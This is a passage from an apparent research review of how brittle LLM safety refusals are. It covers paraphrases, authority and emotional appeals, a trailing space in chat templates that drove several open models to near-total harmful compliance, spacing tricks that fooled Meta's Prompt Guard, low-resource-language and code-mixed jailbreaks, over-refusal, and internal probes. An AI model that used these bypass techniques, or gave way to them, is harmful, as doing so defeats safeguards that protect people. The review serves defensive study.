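Aamir and Bin Adil had committed to their wordings before collecting data, so they kept the flawed ones and added a second round of judging to separate the two kinds of response. They could do this only because they had read the responses. Someone who looked only at the rates would have reported a large paraphrase effect, when most of the difference came from changing the question.

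Using several wordings also overturned one of their own earlier results. In a previous study with one sentence for each type of objection, the odds that the smallest Llama model would change its answer had seemed about four times as high after an emotional objection as after a plain one. With five wordings of each, the difference disappeared, so the earlier finding applied only to the two sentences tested. The Wharton results could have a similar weakness wherever an appeal depended on one choice of words, although a rise in all 21 combinations is hard to attribute to a few sentences that happened to work well.

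### Surface changes, added context and changed requests

One way to tell whether a change affects only the wording is to ask whether a competent person could reasonably answer the two versions differently. A shop assistant has no reason to treat "Can I get my money back?" differently from "Can I get a refund?" Adding that the manager has already agreed changes more than the wording, because it gives the assistant a claim to check. So does leaving out the date of purchase, because the assistant then can't answer without more information.

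By this test, surface changes include the plain paraphrases that Addepalli and colleagues used, the reworded legal sentences, and the three phrasings in the false-refusal study. The Wharton appeals and the claims to be a lawyer add context about who is asking or why. An instruction to reply only with a label changes the output the user wants, and dropping the request to reconsider changes the task. A vague request can hide what the user wants, so the clarifying question in Joad and colleagues' example was a reasonable reply, not a sign of brittleness.

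If a model's answer changes when only the wording of a request changes, that is evidence of brittleness, provided the tester has ruled out randomness. A change after added context may instead show poor judgement. For example, a model might give out synthesis instructions because the user flattered it, or refuse a harmless question because a lawyer asked it, though neither detail affects how dangerous the answer is. Training on more paraphrases might reduce brittleness without improving the model's judgement.

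Mismatched generalisation, the idea that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand, fits some of the surface results. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) provides the most direct support, because its researchers safety-trained Llama models themselves and so knew exactly which harmful requests the training contained. The trained models refused harmless phrases that resembled those requests, but did so less often as the researchers reworded the phrases to be less similar. This suggests that the models had learned to refuse partly based on wording, which would explain why a harmful request can get through in unfamiliar words and why a harmless one can be refused when its wording resembles the training examples.

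The results for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 are harder to interpret. GPT-4o failed slightly more often on the related questions (3.6%) than on the closer paraphrases (2.2%), as the hypothesis predicts. GPT-3.5 did the opposite, failing on 12% of the related questions and 26% of the paraphrases. To explain the reversal, Addepalli and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training had not included many of the original requests, so staying close to them gave no protection. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it without knowing the training examples. They can measure how far a paraphrase is from the original request, but not from anything the model learned to refuse.

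The hypothesis explains the effects of context less well. In most of the Wharton comparisons, the control and the appeal were similar in length and style, so neither was obviously further from the safety examples. Meincke and colleagues think it most plausible that models learn human responses to social pressure from their training text, and that training for polite, helpful answers then strengthens this tendency. This explanation is closer to competing objectives, the other cause of failure that *Jailbroken* proposed. For the lawyers' prompts, Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that the harmless questions were already near the boundary of what the models would refuse, and that the claim of authority pushed them over it. Almost any edit could change whether a model refuses a request that close to the boundary, even an edit that changes no words.

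## Experiments that change spacing and single characters

An extra space between two words doesn't change the meaning of a request, which is harder to guarantee with a paraphrase. It can still change the model's input, because the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, can turn that space into a separate token.

### How text becomes tokens

A tokenizer works from a fixed vocabulary that developers build before they train the model. One common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair of entries in a large body of text into a new entry, until the vocabulary is big enough. Common words end up as one token and rarer words as several. Most English words follow a space, so many tokenizers store the space as part of the word. As a result, "you" and "you" with a space in front are separate entries.

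The tokenizer may first clean up a message, for instance by removing accents or extra spaces. It then cuts the text into rough pieces, mostly at spaces and punctuation, and splits each piece into tokens from its vocabulary. Each token is replaced with its number in the vocabulary, and the model receives these numbers instead of the letters.

Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* demonstrates the rough cut on "Hello, how are you?", typed with two spaces before "you". The table compares the result with the result for one space, for three older tokenizers. Slashes mark the cuts, and ␣ marks a space that the tokenizer keeps.

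| Tokenizer | One space before "you" | Two spaces before "you" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Hello / , / ␣how / ␣are / ␣you / ? | Hello / , / ␣how / ␣are / ␣ / ␣you / ? |
| BERT | Hello / , / how / are / you / ? | Hello / , / how / are / you / ? |
| T5 | ␣Hello, / ␣how / ␣are / ␣you? | ␣Hello, / ␣how / ␣are / ␣you? |

GPT-2's tokenizer keeps the second space as an extra piece, while the other two drop it. A prompt filter and the model behind it may use different tokenizers, so a stray space could change the input to only one of them. A space inside a word is harder to discard, and all three tokenizers would split "head phones" differently from "headphones".

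### One space at the end of the template

In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe an effect they discovered through an error in another experiment. They had added a space to the end of a model's chat template, after the label that opens the assistant's turn, so the space was the last thing the model processed before it began to answer.

They went on to test 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark on a range of open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, with and without the space. These are some of the results:

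| Model | Harmful output without the space | Harmful output with the space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22% | 79% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

The researchers counted a response as harmful if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. When they checked 80 responses themselves, 74 of the labels were correct. Errors at that rate can't explain Vicuna's jump from 3% to 100%, but they could explain MPT's six-point rise. This method also counts nonsense as harmful. The researchers saw more nonsense when they added certain punctuation marks instead of a space, so the results for those marks are less reliable.

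### Why a space might displace a refusal

Lin and colleagues trace the effect to the text that models learn from. The space before a word is usually part of that word's token, so a space rarely appears as a separate token. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of web text through six tokenizers. With five of them, at least 96% of the tokens that followed a lone space were numbers, while with Falcon's the figure was 53%. On this account, a model that reaches a lone space predicts a number, and a number at the start of an answer usually begins a list. Once the model has started a numbered list of instructions, it is unlikely to refuse.

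The researchers tested this by comparing each model's most probable next tokens before and after they added the space. For Llama-2 and Llama-3, which the space barely affected, the 100 most probable tokens stayed almost the same. For the affected models, the two lists had little in common, so the space had changed much more than the probability of one word. MPT's list changed about as much as Vicuna's, but its harmful output hardly rose, so a large change in the list doesn't always make a model's output more harmful.

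The first token of each answer supports the list explanation more directly. No model began with a number when the template was unaltered. With the added space, Guanaco did so 98% of the time, Mistral 97% and Vicuna 82%. The explanation fits other models less well. ChatGLM's harmful output rose by 54 points, but its answers never began with a number. Llama-7B's rose by 91 points, and its first token was a space with or without the change to the template, though a number may have come next.

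The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Lin and colleagues trained two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 general instructions, but put a space token in front of each example for one copy. When they added the space to the template, the copy trained without it produced harmful output 99% of the time, compared with 23% for the copy trained with it. Since the examples were otherwise identical, the gap is most likely due to what each copy had learned to write after a lone space. The repair was narrow, because punctuation marks could still undo the refusals of the copy trained with the space.

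This may also explain why the added space did not affect Llama-2, which normally begins every answer with a space anyway.

Models still seemed to understand the request despite the space. On a set of school maths problems, the space lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy only slightly, far less than it reduced the model's safe responses. As mismatched generalisation predicts, the model's abilities carried over to the altered input better than its refusals did.

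### Who can add that space

An ordinary user can't add a space after the label that opens the assistant's turn, because the template places everything they type before that label. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a stray space in a customer's message would have the same effect. Developers can add one, either by writing the template or by using a service that lets them supply the start of the model's answer. A trailing space is an easy mistake to make in a template, and it would affect every conversation.

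Adding the space alone did not weaken either commercial model in the study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced no harmful output with or without it, and GPT-3.5's rate of harmful output fell from 19% to 15%. Some other single characters raised the rates for both models, to as much as 33% for Claude and 58% for GPT-3.5, again measured by counting responses without refusal phrases.

These models are now old, so their failure rates shouldn't be used to judge current products, but the explanation for the failures has held up better. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Olmo-3-7B, an open base model (one that has not yet had the training that turns it into a chatbot). They supplied the first word of its answer to 200 unsafe prompts and changed only the whitespace and punctuation before that word. Switching from one version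 to the other raised the refusal rate from 38.3% to 81.9% and cut the rate of harmful responses from 42.4% to 0.2%.

Wang and colleagues also changed the training data, which Lin and colleagues had only examined. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of Olmo's training text and retrained the model. The accuracy of answers to maths problems that began with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. An opening word can evidently get its effect from the text that followed it in training, even if the word has nothing to do with the task. However, the researchers made this change only for reasoning tasks, so the link to refusals is indirect. The spacing effect also reversed in two Qwen3 base models, which refused less with the version that had made Olmo refuse more.

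*Latent Undertow* (2026) tested typos in the user's prompt. It compared responses from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to clean prompts and to two versions with typos, one of which altered every second word. The decision to refuse changed in 27 of 294 pairs of responses to harmful prompts (9.2%). Fifteen changed towards compliance, mostly with the heavier typos, and twelve towards refusal.

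Typos may not have caused all 27 changes. No test condition reran the clean prompt, and Larsen's repeated runs, described earlier, produced changes without any edit. Chance would also tend to produce a nearly even split like this one. At most, ordinary typing errors had a modest effect on these three models, far smaller than the jump from 3% to 100%.

### Spacing and characters in ordinary tasks

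Small changes in the text also affect tasks where the model has no reason to refuse, which suggests that safety training is not the only cause. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a few worked examples before each multiple-choice question and varied only the character that separated the examples. Across 30 characters, the gap between the best and worst scores on a general knowledge test was 18 to 29 percentage points for three small open models and 46 points for GPT-4o. A Llama model with nearly nine times as many parameters was no less sensitive to the separator than the smaller Llama.

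The gap between the best and worst scores depends on the most extreme of 30 results, much as ASR@N depends on the worst of many attempts. GPT-4o averaged 69% but scored 33% with its worst separator, more than four standard deviations below average. Most separators must therefore have made much less difference than the 46-point gap suggests. Naming the separator in the instructions improved scores, by 14 points for one Qwen model.

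In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, to isolate the tokenizer's part in this. They asked the models simple questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, then repeated the questions with changes that native speakers had prepared. They measured each model's drop in accuracy as a share of its original accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% drop.

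Typos, spacing errors, look-alike letters and similar noise caused an average drop of 15% in English and 21% in the other languages. In one Turkish example, the phrase "gün sayısı" (day count) loses its space, and Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits the result into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". The piece "ns" joins the end of the first word to the start of the second, so the model no longer receives either word intact.

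The tokenizer mattered, but perhaps less than the paper suggests. Averaged over all types of change, the most robust model lost 17% of its accuracy, and the other 13 lost between 22% and 27%. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design matters more than model size, because models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%. That four-point improvement is almost as large as the spread among the other 13 tokenizers. The researchers also chose questions that most of the models answered correctly in their original form, so some decline was likely after any change. The models were base models, so it is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots.

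Unusual tokens sometimes do little damage. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split the same text into different tokens from the same vocabulary. Models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their usual performance across 20 benchmarks, and stronger models tended to lose less. Results outside English are less reassuring. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.7% of its performance, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. The models were most sensitive in languages that tokenizers already split into many pieces.

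Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, looked for confusion between tokens that stand for the same word. In more than 11,000 trials, they bracketed words in news articles and asked open models to replace them. Sometimes a model returned the same word as a different token, typically swapping the version with a leading space for the one without. The researchers call these "phantom edits" and argue that the model treats the new token as a new word. When they blocked the tokens involved, phantom edits fell to between 0% and 5% of trials, and most models also left fewer words unchanged.

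The brackets may cause some of these cases. A word directly after a bracket has no space attached, so a model that copies the word and leaves out the bracket would also switch tokens. This would be an ordinary failure to follow the instruction, with no confusion about what counts as a new word.

### Prompt Guard and its successor

Guard models also use tokenizers. According to the OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed*, a researcher found in July 2024 that altered spacing and punctuation could mislead Meta's first Prompt Guard, a small model that screens prompts for attempts to override a system's instructions. Meta released a successor in April 2025 as part of a larger set of security tools, described in The Hacker News' *Meta Launches LlamaFirewall Framework* (2025).

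The model card that accompanies Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lists a modified tokenizer designed to resist inserted spaces and fragmented tokens. Meta also added training data and changed the training objective. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the larger new model catches 97.5% of attacks in Meta's private test, up from 21.2%.

Meta credits that improvement to the new training objective, and the card gives no separate result for altered spacing, so the improvement doesn't measure the spacing repair. Still, changing the tokenizer addresses a likely cause of the fault and should cover more than the examples in the original report. In *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta tells developers to move to the new version. Products that still run the old one would keep the fault.

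### Cleaning the text before the model reads it

A developer can also clean the text before it reaches the tokenizer, without changing the tokenizer itself. This normalisation can include collapsing repeated spaces, deleting invisible characters and replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets. Several recent tests cover classifiers, which resemble a chatbot's filters more than the chatbot itself.

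*Baszta* (2026), the most relevant paper, tested a safety classifier for Polish. Across six kinds of character change, 8.7% of the classifier's predictions differed from those for the clean text. Normalising the text cut this to 3.0% and reversed most of the effect of inserted spaces. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors of AI-written text and found that collapsing repeated spaces restored detection to between 90% and 100% of its normal level.

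Each cleaning step repairs only one kind of change. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), NFKC, a standard procedure that turns decorative characters into plain ones, didn't convert look-alike letters from other alphabets, so the researchers added a table of replacements. Collapsing repeated spaces wouldn't repair "head phones", which contains only one space. Software would have to recognise the split word, and it might then join words the customer meant to keep apart.

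It also matters when the text is normalised. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of AI-written text, benefited from normalising the text it was given to check. Normalising its training text as well was a mistake, because that removed the altered examples it could have learned from.

Normalisation can remove information that users need. One TokSuite model handled decorative characters unusually well because its tokenizer applies NFKC, but NFKC also prevents the model from reproducing them. Spaces carry meaning in some programming languages, so a coding assistant that collapsed them could break a user's program. Removing a single punctuation mark can also change meaning. *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates small changes for testing, notes that "it's" becomes a different word without its apostrophe.

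A shop's chatbot could safely collapse repeated spaces in most questions about refunds. It would have to do this before the text reaches either the filter or the model, or the two might still receive different text. It would also have to clean the finished template, because cleaning only the customer's message would leave a stray space like the one Lin and colleagues added.

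## Comparisons of the same request across languages

In 2023, GPT-4 and other language models refused harmful requests less often in low-resource languages than in English. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reports that GPT-4 engaged with under 1% of such requests in English and about half in Zulu. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports unsafe answers to 3.6% of requests in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones.

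Newer results vary far more from model to model, and some models now do worse in English.

### Newer models on the 2023 requests

For the 2023 test, native speakers translated 315 English requests into nine other languages, including Chinese, Thai and Swahili. Researchers still use this set, called MultiJail. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran it on 13 newer models, collecting 81,900 pairs of prompts and responses. They compared the rate of unsafe answers in three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) with the rate in four high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese).

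| Model | Low-resource rate minus high-resource rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the gap is half a point or less. Lee and colleagues write that Google's frontier models are also within one point, but their figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8 points, which they don't mark as statistically significant. They describe all 13 models as releases from 2025 or 2026, although Llama 3.1-8B, EXAONE 3.5 and Gemma-2-9B are older. The first two are also small and have the largest gaps, so age and size may explain much of the remaining differences, though not the gap for Mistral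 Large 3, which is recent and very large.

Across all 13 models, the unsafe rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones. Lee and colleagues report that chance could explain this difference (p = 0.24), but a test that counted every response separately would give a far smaller p-value. The average is not very informative because it mixes models with no gap and models with a large one.

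The gap for plain requests may be somewhat larger than the table shows. The replication collected exactly twice the 40,950 responses that one pass through MultiJail with 13 models would produce. Deng and colleagues had tested each request in two versions, one plain and one with added text meant to weaken the safeguards, and language made less difference when the text was added. If the replication also used both versions, its figures average the two.

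Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, gave the same requests to 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models and collected 1.9 million responses. Each configuration was one of 16 models at particular sampling settings. Twenty-two configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. GPT models, by contrast, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

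Zhang and colleagues found that Grok didn't understand the question in 2.2% of its responses, too few to explain why it seemed safer in Bengali. They have no explanation for the reversal. It recurred on a second set of requests, where 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. Eight of these were GPT configurations that had not reversed on the first set, so the choice of requests also matters.

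These results only partly fit mismatched generalisation, which predicts weaker refusals in languages that safety training barely covered. Llama 3.1-8B's results match that prediction, but Grok's contradict it. The small gaps for GPT-5.2 and the Claude models would fit if their developers had extended safety training to more languages, but outsiders can't check whether they did. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) supports part of the idea with experiments in which the training data was known. It covered 12 European languages and found that training models to refuse in English alone did not make them safe in the others, even for the same kinds of harm.

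### Korean wording and a Korean setting

The MultiJail replication was a side experiment for Lee and colleagues. Their main study tested whether a model's responses depend on the language of a request or on the country it is about. They wrote or adapted 1,235 harmful tasks on subjects such as terrorism, fraud and military secrets, and professional translators put them into Korean. For the 670 tasks that mentioned particular places or institutions, the translators also moved the setting from the United States to South Korea, so each of these tasks had an American and a Korean version in both languages. Three judge models voted on which harmful details each response contained, and the researchers turned the votes into a score out of 100 that gave more weight to more dangerous information.

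Korean wording lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average across 14 models, and a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. The largest drop from wording was 28 points, for Mistral Large 3, which had been clearly less safe in low-resource languages on MultiJail.

Much of this effect came from the style of the prompts. The original tasks used elaborate tactics that testers had refined in English against American models, and translation may have made those tactics less effective. When Lee and colleagues cut each task down to one or two plain sentences, the average effect of Korean wording shrank to 0.9 points, now measured as the share of requests that models answered. That average combines opposite results. The share was 4.5 points lower in Korean than in English for the five closed models, whose weights the companies keep private, and 6.0 points higher for the five general-purpose open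 models. The other four models were Korean and had mixed results. The general-purpose open models thus appeared safer in Korean when tested with elaborate prompts but less safe when tested with plain requests.

Some of the apparent safety in Korean was over-refusal. Each harmful task had a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, and some models refused the harmless ones up to about twice as often in Korean. Refusals don't account for the whole drop, because 12 of the 14 models still had lower harm scores in Korean among responses that engaged with the request.

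### Ten languages with human annotators

Government testers found a modest gap between languages that was not limited to low-resource ones. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a project led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with partners including Japan, Kenya, France and the UK. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A language model judged the responses, then human annotators reviewed them, and the human verdict counted wherever the two disagreed.

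On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The report does not identify which model had which result. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, including in Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of training text, but all were within about 10% to 15% of the English result.

Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable responses to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on a single type of harm, so readers could learn little about either model from a single safety figure for that language.

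The institutes used one run per language for these results, after repeated trial runs in a few languages had seemed consistent. Most languages also had few annotators. Small differences between languages could therefore easily be noise. An acceptable response had to be relevant as well as safe, so a model could lose points by rambling. The annotators saw more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, which makes it harder to tell how much of the lag in those languages is due to unsafe responses.

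### Somali: few refusals and few usable answers

Counting incoherent answers separately changes the results of these comparisons considerably. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small open models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, running each version once at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the responses into refusals, compliance and unclear output, which included gibberish, off-topic text and replies in an unrelated language. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, later added 50 harmless Somali prompts and judged those answers by hand.

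| Model | English: refused | Somali: refused | Somali: complied | Somali: unclear | Harmless Somali prompts: helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 32% |

Which model looks most dangerous in Somali depends on whether the comparison counts only refusals or also the quality of the answers. By refusal rate, Llama looks the most dangerous, with a gap of 93 points between English and Somali, and Gemma the least, with a gap of 40. But of the 30 Somali responses that the judge labelled as compliance, Dahir found only nine that were coherent harmful passages mainly in Somali, and Gemma, the model with the best refusal rate, wrote all nine.

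Aya refused far less often in Somali than in English, but it also complied less often (4% compared with 17%). It refused 34% of the harmless Somali prompts, so its refusals in Somali were a poor guide to whether a request was harmful.

Dahir therefore treats the 40-to-93-point gaps as a loss of explicit refusals and warns against reading them as a rise in harmful help. The loss still matters because some of the requests were about self-harm, and a person in distress needs a clear reply, which these models mostly failed to give in Somali.

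The Somali results also look more consistent with the MultiJail replication when both count unsafe answers. Llama-3.1-8B complied with none of the English requests and 12% of the Somali ones, a gap of 12 points, compared with 17.4 points on MultiJail. Gemma-2-9B complied with none of the English requests and 10% of the Somali ones, compared with a gap of 0.7 points on MultiJail. The languages and judges differ, so the gaps needn't match, but they are much closer to each other than to 93 points.

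Familiarity with the English requests may explain part of the refusal gap. Dahir took them from two public benchmarks that the models may have seen in training, but the models almost certainly had not seen the Somali versions. Uneven tokenization is another possible cause. All four tokenizers split Somali words into more than two tokens on average, compared with about 1.1 for English. Gemma's tokenizer split them the least, which fits its higher refusal rate, but Aya's split them the second least and Aya refused the least often.

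Dahir also translated the requests, labelled the 34 responses that the judge declined to assess, and checked a sample of 74 of the judge's other verdicts. Dahir agreed with all 74, but because one person's priorities shaped every step, this is weaker support than a second annotator's agreement would have been.

Poor command of a language doesn't explain every gap between languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages while still answering harmless ones, and that the harm remained detectable inside the model.

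### When only part of a request changes language

People who speak two languages often mix them in one message. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, split each of 190 harmful requests into two parts, the requested action and the harmful subject. They put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish and left any connecting words in English, which gave nine versions of every request. The most informative comparison is between two versions that use the same foreign language for different parts, such as one with only the action in Chinese and one with only the subject in Chinese.

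Switching which part was in the foreign language changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate by 5.3 points in both Spanish and Chinese. DeepSeek's rate changed by 5.3 points in Spanish and hardly at all in Chinese. None of these differences remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Mistral Small 4's difference of 13.7 points in Spanish did remain significant, but the researchers added that model after seeing the first results. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the requests in every version.

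A tester who records only that a prompt was "half Spanish" could therefore miss something that affects the decision, at least for some models. The cause is uncertain because the harmful subject was usually the longer part, so the switch also changed how much foreign text the prompt contained. The sample is also selective, because the study began with 300 requests and dropped those that didn't divide cleanly or that failed automatic checks in any version, which removed every request about copyright.

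In these widely used languages, fewer refusals usually brought more harmful answers. Mistral's 13.7-point change in refusals came with an 11.1-point change in unsafe answers in the opposite direction. In Dahir's test, Llama's refusal rate fell by 93 points in Somali, but its compliance rate rose by only 12 points, and little of that compliance was coherent. A fall in the refusal rate therefore doesn't show by itself how much harm increased, because a model that doesn't refuse may have misunderstood the request, given only general information or produced nonsense.

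Even in the Chinese and Spanish study, the two measures gave different results for some responses. Human annotators read 185 responses and concluded that 21 were not refusals, but judged only 15 to be unsafe. At least six responses therefore neither refused nor gave dangerous help.

Misunderstanding probably didn't cause the differences for Gemini. When Zhou and colleagues asked it to restate the requests, it recovered both parts for 70.4% of the prompts. Among requests it understood in both versions, switching the foreign part still made a difference of 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese. These figures are less certain because the sample is smaller, and requests that a model understands may differ from the rest in other ways.

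### Errors in translation

A bad translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. In MultiJail, one translation of "hot-wire a car" meant "warm a car", so a model that answered it wasn't complying with a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of the dataset's Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. The raters found 40 that were poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems, although Deng and colleagues, who built MultiJail, had used human translators and aimed for more than 97% to pass a quality check.

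These translation errors explain some of the most extreme results but not the general pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much harder each request was to handle safely in a given language, after allowing for the model and for the language as a whole. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these estimates. But the 50 most extreme cases included six severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. Bad translations can therefore seriously distort conclusions drawn from a few prompts, but they matter less for averages over hundreds.

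An accurate translation can also change the request, because laws and customs differ. The Canadian team in the joint exercise evaluated Cantonese responses from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer would be legal there. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 perfectly translated prompts with unusually large gaps. In 12, the speakers found an idea foreign to their culture or a phrase that had become less threatening.

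A model rated 45 of the 315 original English requests in MultiJail as benign or mostly benign, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Refusing that question would be over-refusal, but it can still raise a model's safety score.

### Judges who disagree

In the joint exercise, the judge model and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Japanese lagged behind English by at most about 15%, so the judge's errors could have hidden the gap or created a false one. The judge and the annotators disagreed most often over responses that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information, which the judge often accepted and the annotators did not. Lee and colleagues also found that most of their candidate judges agreed less well with people in Korean than in English.

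Judges label refusals more reliably than harm. In the pilot for the Chinese and Spanish study, replacing one judge with another raised Gemini's rate of unsafe answers from 6.4% to 17.4% for the same responses. The two judges agreed on whether Gemini had refused in 97.9% of cases. Partly for this reason, Zhou and colleagues chose refusal as their main measure. This makes their comparisons more stable, but the more important question of whether answers are unsafe still depends on the less reliable label.

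Studies also differ in how they count nonsensical answers. Dahir did not count them as refusals, which widened the gap between English and Somali. Deng and colleagues classed them as invalid but kept them in the total when calculating the unsafe rate, which would have made a low-resource language look safer.

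## Measurements inside models: harm recognised but not refused

When a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Swahili, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. In the first case, the model needs more or better safety training. In the second, it needs a stronger link between recognising harm and refusing. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that researchers cannot distinguish these cases by their refusal rates.

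If a model answers both a paraphrase and a translation of a harmful request but recognises the harm in only one, the two failures have different causes. Researchers can look for this difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, but outside users can't see them.

### Probes and AUC

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that turns some of these activations into a single score. Researchers leave the model unchanged, record its activations for prompts they have labelled harmful or harmless, and train the probe to give the harmful ones higher scores.

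Researchers often summarise a probe's performance as its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one. Here is an example with invented scores:

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | AUC | Harmful prompts scoring above 6 |
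|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9, 7, 4 | 5, 2, 1 | 0.89 | 2 of 3 |
| Translation | 5, 3, 0 | 1, −2, −3 | 0.89 | 0 of 3 |

Three harmful and three harmless prompts make nine pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9. Translation lowers every score by four points, so their order and the AUC stay the same. But if the model refuses only prompts that score above 6, it refuses two of the harmful prompts in English and none in translation.

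*Latent Undertow*, the study of typing errors, found a similar effect in a real probe. A few typos in each message barely lowered the probe's AUC, from 0.998 to 0.9925. But when the probe was set to flag 1% of harmless messages, it caught only 85.4% of malicious messages with typos, down from 97.4% without them.

A high AUC doesn't prove that the model recognises harm, because the probe may have learned something simpler. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were at least 98.8% accurate on prompts like those in their training data, but at most 43.4% accurate on harmful prompts from two other public collections. The probes had largely learned typical phrasing and alarming words. When the researchers replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, the probes still flagged most of the resulting harmless prompts.

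Even a good probe provides only correlational evidence, because the model may not use the information the probe finds. A causal test changes the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes too. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, strengthening a harmfulness signal led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Changing a separate refusal signal tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. This suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, so one could fail without the other.

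### Recognition in 23 languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, June 2026) looks for this kind of failure in three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers grouped 23 languages by their share of web text into ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They tested 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language, using Google Translate for the non-English versions. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

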